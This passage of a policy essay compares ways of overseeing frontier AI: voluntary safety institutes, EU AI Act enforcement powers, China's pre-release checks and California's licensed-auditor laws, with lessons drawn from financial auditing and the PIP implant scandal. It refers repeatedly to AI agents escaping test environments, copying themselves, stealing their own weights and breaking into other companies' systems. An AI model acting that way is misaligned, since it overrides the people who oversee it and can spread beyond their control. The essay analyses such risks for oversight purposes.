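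A new government can redirect these institutes without passing a law. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings, while others think it might bring the centre more attention and money.

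Jade Leung, who helped to build AISI, stepped back from her full-time job as its chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But AISI has gained standing under Burnham, who became prime minister in July. He has asked it to publish proposals for international standards and wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks. A later prime minister could reverse this as easily as the US government changed course.

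Instability does more damage to an institute that relies on companies' goodwill than to a regulator with legal powers. A regulator can still demand documents after its director leaves, whereas an institute without that power may lose the person whom the companies trusted with their models.

### Whether cooperation brings better access

Defenders of the voluntary model mainly argue that cooperation brings access that compulsion might lose. AISI says it can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". In April, Transformer reported that Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and AISI, alarming central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries. Britain had access that governments less close to Anthropic did not.

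An order might also fail to extract what developers' staff know, because it is easier to require a company to hand over a model than to make its engineers explain quickly and candidly why the model behaves oddly. California's experience with its subpoenas to OpenAI suggests the same, if the state's complaint is accurate. AISI has a further reason to be cautious about compulsion, because most of the companies it tests are American and could delay releasing their models in Britain if British law made testing a burden.

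Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The British government has so far relied on companies' cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but it announces no requirement to accept that help.

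The defence is persuasive about the depth of access but weak about which developers and government bodies it covers. Goodwill works best with developers that already want testing, which are probably not the ones that most need it. Relying on goodwill also lets developers choose which government bodies get access. In April, Transformer reported that the NSA was using Mythos while CISA, the agency responsible for defending American civilian networks, reportedly had no access.

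Legal powers need not end cooperation. A government could keep a voluntary testing institute and give a separate regulator the power to step in when a company refuses to cooperate. The European Union's AI Office already has some powers to demand information and access. The institutes' defenders would have a stronger case if they could show that developers share less with a tester backed by a regulator. The experience of AISI and its American counterpart cannot settle this, because neither has had such backing.

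### Contracting the testing out

A government with $10 million a year for testing might prefer to pay someone else to run the tests, or let developers pay. In February 2025 the American institute made an agreement along these lines with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two would design tests together, and developers of any size could have Scale run them on their models and share the results with government institutes if they wished. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

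The agreement still operates. In late October 2026, some 20 months after the announcement, Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark produced under it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

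The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government should also interpret the results and make any policy decisions. This division of labour makes sense because officials know which dangers worry them and Scale knows how to build a test. Scale has kept the questions private.

DualChem, though, provides no evidence about containment, because it measures what a model knows and whether it refuses, not the developer's controls. Another weakness of the terms is that a developer can withhold a result it dislikes from the government.

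The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use different contractors for the classified tests under the executive order, namely federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. The proposal would add time and expense, but it would give the NSA's judgements a second reviewer, which they now lack. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and no developer would be obliged to take part.

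## Regulators with powers to compel

Until August 2026, the European Union depended on developers' goodwill, as Britain and the United States do. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, although AISI had been able to test it. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU can now demand information about a model and access to it, and can fine a company that refuses.

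The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks providers must address. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a provider from these duties.

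### From a request to a fine

| Article | Power | When the EU can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider meets its duties | Requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through appointed experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | Request compliance, measures against a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | If a breach or a serious risk calls for it | None |
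| 101 | Fine the provider | After an intentional or negligent breach | None |

Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first receiving an unsatisfactory answer from the provider, particularly if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has sent it a formal alert under Article 90. Before the evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

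An evaluation by the European Commission could go deeper than anything developers have so far offered outsiders. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. Unlike METR's agreement with Anthropic, the regulation does not exclude model architecture. It covers access to the model and its infrastructure, but does not mention private interviews with staff or reading internal chat. To check how a company responds to alarms, the AI Office would depend more on the documents it can demand under Article 91.

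The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which keeps the test questions secret. The Commission would then have to supervise the model on its own. AISI was slow to discover what its agents did in July, which shows how hard such supervision can be.

Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the European market, but the developer could keep running it internally unless the Commission also managed to impose measures on that use. A power to order a shutdown, like the one proposed in California, would be more direct.

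The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A provider risks a fine for breaking its duties under the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

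### What the AI Office has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission took its first formal step at the end of August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and distinguishes two sets of letters.

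One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Press reports have sometimes merged the two, so the figure of 30 is not a reliable count of the developers that had to answer questions about containment.

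In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent them more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

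Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, although several news outlets called the October requests an investigation. When she spoke, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August letters. The companies did answer, whereas California's attorney general complains that OpenAI gave him very little. But the Commission has not released the answers, so the public cannot judge them.

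The Commission has also begun building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it would have to run evaluations on the provider's systems or those of an appointed expert.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's page. Meta publicly declined to sign the same month the Code was published. The Act also binds companies that have not signed, and they have to show in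 some other way that they comply.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists self-replication among the possible causes. Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control for each of its models with systemic risk. The chapter covers the theft of model weights separately, under security.

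Signatories must bring in independent evaluators, alongside their own testers, for the full risk assessment before a model's release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different danger, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The second applies if the signatory searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It can then go ahead alone, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

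The second exception is understandable, because harmless models could be delayed if every release had to wait for a scarce specialist. But it weakens the check most in areas with the fewest experts, such as loss of control. A developer could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office would notice only if it examined how the developer had searched.

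The signatory also judges which evaluators are qualified. The chapter requires expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, sound information security and a promise to keep trade secrets, but no public body licenses evaluators against these criteria. The signatory explains its choice to the AI Office afterwards. Evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but the chapter does not specify how large a fee creates dependence.

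During training, signatories only have to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, and they don't have to involve outsiders. Apollo Research's complaint that outside testing comes too late therefore also applies to the Code. Outside checks on the security of model weights are weaker still. A signatory needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and its duties to protect the weights end if it publishes them.

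After a model's release, the Code gives outside evaluators more access and protection than most voluntary arrangements do. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 working days. These terms provide a limited version of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, though each company chooses its evaluators.

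The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's theft of its own weights, but the five days begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A developer that monitors its agents badly will therefore have less to report, and may look safer to a regulator than one that monitors them well.

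### A more autonomous model

Suppose an American signatory trains a model that can work alone for days and is much better than its predecessor at copying itself. The company wants to sell the model in Europe. It notifies the Commission under Article 52 that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and tests the model internally during training.

Before release, the company has to find an outside evaluator to test for loss of control, because a model with much higher scores does not qualify as similarly safe. It might choose Apollo. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, nearly twice the longest continuous access that OpenAI reported giving outside testers in 2025. Apollo should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where the tests need them, the model's raw reasoning and internal calculations.

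The company then decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. It explains the decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the day the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report contains all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. The company attaches Apollo's own report as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the public receives at most a summary.

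The company does not have to wait for approval before selling the model. If the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, provided that it sends a shorter one without delay. The model could then be on sale for three weeks before officials see the complete evidence.

If the report revealed that Apollo ran out of time on the self-replication tests, the AI Office could ask for the raw results under Article 91, then test the model itself or appoint experts under Article 92. If either found a serious risk, the Commission could request stronger controls or a recall under Article 93, and fine the company if it refused.

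### Internal use outside the EU

The answer changes if the company keeps the model in California for its own researchers. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* confirmed that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the official said they do apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

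Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to unreleased models. Those who say it does not have a serious argument. The Act treats a model as available on the market once someone supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a developer whose agents break out of a test has not supplied them to anyone. But if the Act did not apply, a company could harm Europeans with an unreleased model without breaching the Act. A court will probably have to decide.

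Even if the Commission wins, it would gain power over an unreleased model only after the model had escaped, which is too late to prevent uncontrolled proliferation.

The Code applies earlier when a company does intend to release the model in Europe. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, and to continue using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the official's assurance about testing. In its Model Report, the company must also describe how it has used the model, including to build other models. The AI Office would therefore learn something about internal use, but possibly only months later, and it may receive no report at all on a model that is never released in Europe.

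Defenders of the Act can reply that access to the European market gives the Commission leverage over companies wherever they train. A request under Article 92 applies to a model on an American server if the provider sells it in Europe, and the fine depends on worldwide turnover. This leverage is real for products but much weaker for a model used mainly to speed up the company's own research, since the company could keep it out of Europe and lose little.

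### China's checks before release

China intervenes earlier, though for other reasons. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the authorities test such services before launch and can withhold approval, a step with no equivalent in European law.

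The technical requirements for this assessment, published in 2024 and since turned into a national standard, list 31 risks that companies must check for, and loss of control is not among them. Most concern what a service produces, such as content that breaches "core socialist values", discrimination or unreliable answers. The 2024 document includes advice to be cautious with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it prescribes no test for either. Later official guidance discusses loss of control more fully but does not make testing for it a condition of release.

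The interim rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a highly autonomous model internally without this assessment, much as an American developer could without a European check. China's system is evidence that a state can make companies wait for approval, but it tells us almost nothing about whether officials can assess containment.

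### Staff and speed

Critics of the European system doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led drafting of the safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the Office's existing experts but wrote that there were "not many" and that deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended copying AISI, which hired from the leading developers by headhunting, paying well and deciding quickly.

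A hundred people could do a lot if the number of companies stayed small. The chairs assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which would mean about 7 to 20 staff for each, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic. But the chairs also warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and the same staff would then have very little time for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold or concentrated on the most capable models.

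The Commission can get expert advice from the scientific panel. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the panel's 60 members must be independent of providers, and the Commission pays them for tasks it gives them. However, they are only advisers, and they did not meet in person until 23 November (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

Outside evaluators could add capacity, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many of them as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have current agreements with OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between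 the most experienced evaluators and the most independent ones.

The shortage of experts will probably mean few evaluations in the next year or two. But voluntary arrangements draw on the same small group of people, so the shortage is a poor reason to do without powers to compel. A regulator can also make companies produce much of the evidence at their own expense, leaving its own staff to look for gaps.

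The other common complaint is that the procedure is too slow for AI. Going by Mätzler's date, officials were still reading the replies eleven weeks after the first letters. A fine could take far longer, since it would come only after the company had seen the evidence and responded. Delay matters more for a decision about a dangerous model already in use than for a fine, which can still deter the next breach.

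In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and a breach must appear likely on first examination. The Commission would still need officials who could recognise the danger from a Model Report within days and were confident enough to stop a major product on incomplete evidence. Virkkunen has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), but the AI Office will face a harder decision when a company calls its system safe.

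## Private auditors licensed by the state

The European AI Office can appoint outside experts, but its own officials decide what to investigate and what to do about the results. Governments could delegate more of the work through a hybrid model, in which the state sets the outcome that companies must achieve and licenses private auditors to check them, while a public body checks the auditors. For containment, a state might require that no model be able to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. The auditors would choose the tests, examine the monitoring and try to steal the weights. An auditor that did this badly would lose its licence.

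### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on their earlier paper, they argued that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into good rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing, licensed private regulators.

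The government would decide how much risk is acceptable. Besides auditing its clients, each private regulator would work out its own methods of keeping them within that limit. One might send inspectors and another might write software that monitors training runs. If the software worked as well and cost less, developers would move to the second regulator, and the first would have to improve. Hadfield and Clark hoped that this competition would produce better ways of regulating, which a government department has little incentive to invent.

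One objection is that developers would switch to the most lenient regulator. Licensing is meant to prevent this, because the government can revoke a regulator's licence if its clients miss the government's target. That works if the government can tell whether the target has been missed. Officials can count road accidents, but uncontrolled proliferation would be rare and perhaps impossible to reverse.

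If a regulator oversees five developers for ten years and none of their models escapes, those 50 company-years are still compatible, under the rule of three, with a risk of up to about 6 per cent a year at each company. A careless regulator whose clients each ran a 2 per cent risk every year would have a 36 per cent chance of the same record. The government would need to judge regulators by something more frequent, such as how often agents leave their test environments, or by repeating a sample of their checks. Both require skilled officials, whom Hadfield and Clark think governments lack, but repeating one audit in ten takes far fewer experts than doing all of them.

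Fathom, the nonprofit Freedman runs, has promoted a version with "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom says that companies would opt in to most verification in return for a trusted mark and more legal certainty. But it thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and it concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. So for containment, even the model's main campaigners now put less weight on the competition that was supposed to make it work.

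### Registration under AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq describes the laws as the first such framework in the country. Neither requires a developer to be audited.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer does so would probably count. A test of whether a model can copy itself might not count unless it formed part of such an audit, and METR could probably do much of its present work without registering.

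Registration is mostly a matter of disclosure. Auditors tell the agency about their services, certifications, standards and procedures, and they pay an annual fee. They do not sit an examination, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. Once registered, they have to follow several rules:

- They must keep reports and the supporting evidence for at least ten years.
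- They may not audit their own work, including any system or control that they materially designed, built or ran for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Their staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work could soon affect Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire could not later audit any monitoring that it had materially helped design. The rule on auditors taking jobs with developers is weaker. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start work there as soon as the audit ends.

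The auditor gives the audited company a report, which must describe the results, ways to fix any deficiencies, and the limits of the audit, including material gaps in access. That last requirement is stronger than the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot. Californians will be able to look up auditors in the registry, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the state.

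Oversight of the auditors depends largely on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. The agency can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law does not provide for routine inspections of auditors' work. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

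Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of the cost of even this light supervision, under an earlier version of the bill, as $5 million to $10 million a year. The federal testing centre's whole budget is about $10 million. The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 20 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, which the big accounting firms could afford more easily than a small nonprofit that knows more about AI.

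### Credentials under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary credential. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to relevant funding, but it need not report what it found at any developer.

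The law has many provisions on auditors but almost none on how safe a model has to be. Earlier versions had more on safety. One would have required certifying bodies to explain how they would reduce the risks from models' autonomy and from "exfiltration", the removal of weights from a developer's computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the different structure the bill had by July 2026. A new state commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with the law and an advanced standard for going well beyond it. IVOs would have had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there.

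The commission and both standards were cut before the bill passed. California therefore has only part of the hybrid model. It can approve auditors and, once it has written the procedures, suspend them, but SB 813 sets no safety outcome for them to verify. An IVO assessing containment would have to use its own standard, the industry's or the developer's.

Fathom sponsored SB 813, and several technology trade associations opposed it. Another California bill, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement in 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

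### What an audit does for a developer in court

Audits under SB 813 were voluntary, and the bill originally gave developers a large incentive to buy one. A developer facing a claim for injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that an approved body had certified the model. A later version replaced this defense with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

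The final law offers much less. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's lawyers find the exact meaning unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the plaintiff, for example if it found the shutdown procedures inadequate and the developer did nothing about them.

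Dropping the shield was probably right, because the state has no safety standard yet and nobody has qualified as an IVO. With a strong legal defence on offer, developers would have had reason to look for the least demanding auditor the state would accept. The weaker rule gives developers a modest reason to pay for an audit, and those with the worst controls have little to gain from an audit that documents them.

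### When the laws take effect

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told the agency to move faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing the criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028, set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. It also moves the deadline for opening the registry from 1 January 2029, set by AB 1405, to 1 December 2027.

The order does not mention the ban on unregistered auditors, which still starts on 1 January 2029, so for about 13 months after the registry opens, auditors could work without joining it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the new deadlines. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, but this seems unlikely because he supports stronger rules.

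### The recommendations of November 2026

The same order asked for advice on stronger laws. On 18 November Newsom released the resulting 85-page report, which he offered as a template for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. Everything in the report is a proposal that would need legislation. CalMatters noted that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

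The report's proposals would fill the largest gaps in the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would include models that a company uses only internally, which European law barely covers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

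Hadfield, who helped to invent the idea of licensed auditors, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. The report's support for the idea therefore partly reflects her own, and legislators should not count it as independent confirmation.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service for AI research and safety testing, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors.

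Public computing power could make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used it to analyse the evidence with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A licence would not have removed this dependence, because a licensed auditor still needs something to run its analysis on. A public system such as CalCompute would help only if it could run models good enough for the work.

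The most forceful proposal would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger had passed. Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut their models down.

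Under the present law, an auditor who found an AI system escaping could do no more than warn the company. The proposed power would let the state act on the warning. The state would have to act before the system proliferated uncontrollably, because it cannot recall copies on computers that nobody in California controls. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days now, but an agent that is already copying itself could make many more copies in that time.

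### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 addresses the missing duty more directly by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because an auditor who tested a model in January might have learned little about the one in use by March. The auditor could still establish whether staff read the alarms and practised shutting systems down.

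The FRONTIER Act, which would license IVOs nationally, is still a bill before Congress. An earlier federal proposal, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, would link licensing to enforcement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. According to Fathom, IVOs would oversee the most capable models continuously and alert government lawyers if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat.

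| Scheme | Duty on developers | Who approves auditors | Who receives findings | Possible consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | None | Government Operations Agency | The audited company | A bad auditor can lose its registration or credential | Law; takes effect in stages |
| California's November report | Verification throughout training, development and use | The state | State regulators, without redactions | Revoked licence for an auditor; emergency shutdown of a model | Recommendations |
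| Great American AI Act | Continuous IVO oversight of frontier models | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal attorney general and those of participating states, after a breach or imminent threat | Court order or penalties | Discussion draft |

The federal draft would give licensing to a centre with little money and no permanent director. Licensing auditors takes less technical work than testing every model, but the centre's staff would still have to recognise a bad audit. The draft would also send the most serious findings to people with the power to act on them, a provision Illinois and California could copy without waiting for Congress.

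OpenAI's proposals are weaker than any compulsory scheme with licensed auditors. According to Fathom's summary, developers would hire their own auditors, and the government could advise against releasing a model but not block it. Anthropic's framework, published the same month as the federal draft, would let the government block or deter a release. Fathom has an interest in this comparison because it wants a market for IVOs, but the difference between advising against a release and blocking one is clear.

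### American auditors after Enron

Other industries have relied on private checkers for decades. The closest comparison is financial auditing, where the audited company pays a private firm and a public body inspects the firm's work. Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, with firms reviewing one another. That changed after Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen, collapsed following accounting frauds.

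Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. The PCAOB, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the auditors' opinion.

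Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from abroad. Several governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report material weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that allowed inspections may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is much better than anything available for AI audits.

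Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspection regime began. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Inspections have not made audits reliable. PCAOB inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These rates probably overstate the problem because inspectors often choose riskier audits, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts are wrong. But the rates are still high for a profession with settled standards and two decades of public inspection, neither of which AI auditors have.

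Before 2002, auditors were supervised by people who shared their interests, and that supervision failed. The new system has also had failures. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential information from PCAOB staff about which of its audits inspectors planned to examine, and improved some of the files beforehand. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff training tests. An auditor of AI systems could do the same if it knew which of its audits the state would review.

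Registration alone did not stop BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC permanently barred in 2024 over deliberate failures in work that had gone into more than 1,500 filings. California's AB 1405 copies the register and several of the independence rules from financial auditing but leaves out routine inspections, which have the best evidence behind them. Legislators who want AI audits to work should add inspections before adding more rules about who may register.

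### The PIP breast implants

Under European law, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices chooses and pays a "notified body", a private organisation approved by a national government, to check its products or quality system before it can sell the devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. For years PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

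TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It examined the company's quality system, which looked in order because employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. Purchasing records could have shown that PIP was selling far more implants than its approved gel could fill. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

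The auditor had a public credential and followed a recognised procedure, but the procedure depended on the manufacturer's honesty. AI audits at assurance level one similarly depend on the developer's honesty. A developer could deceive such an auditor by showing it a well-monitored test environment and hiding a riskier one. Records of computing power would be the equivalent of PIP's purchasing records.

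The scandal also exposed weak supervision of the notified bodies. Each country approved its own, standards varied, and a manufacturer could choose a body anywhere in the European Union. American states could recreate this problem if each licensed AI auditors by different criteria and accepted one another's licences. The European Union has since brought in joint assessments, in which experts from several countries examine a notified body. It also requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

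Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for their highest level of assurance, but the medical device rules suggest that these inspections could begin before that level is achievable. An auditor could arrive without notice and ask to see an alarm test or a shutdown drill, even if nobody yet has the tools to verify every chip in a data centre.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

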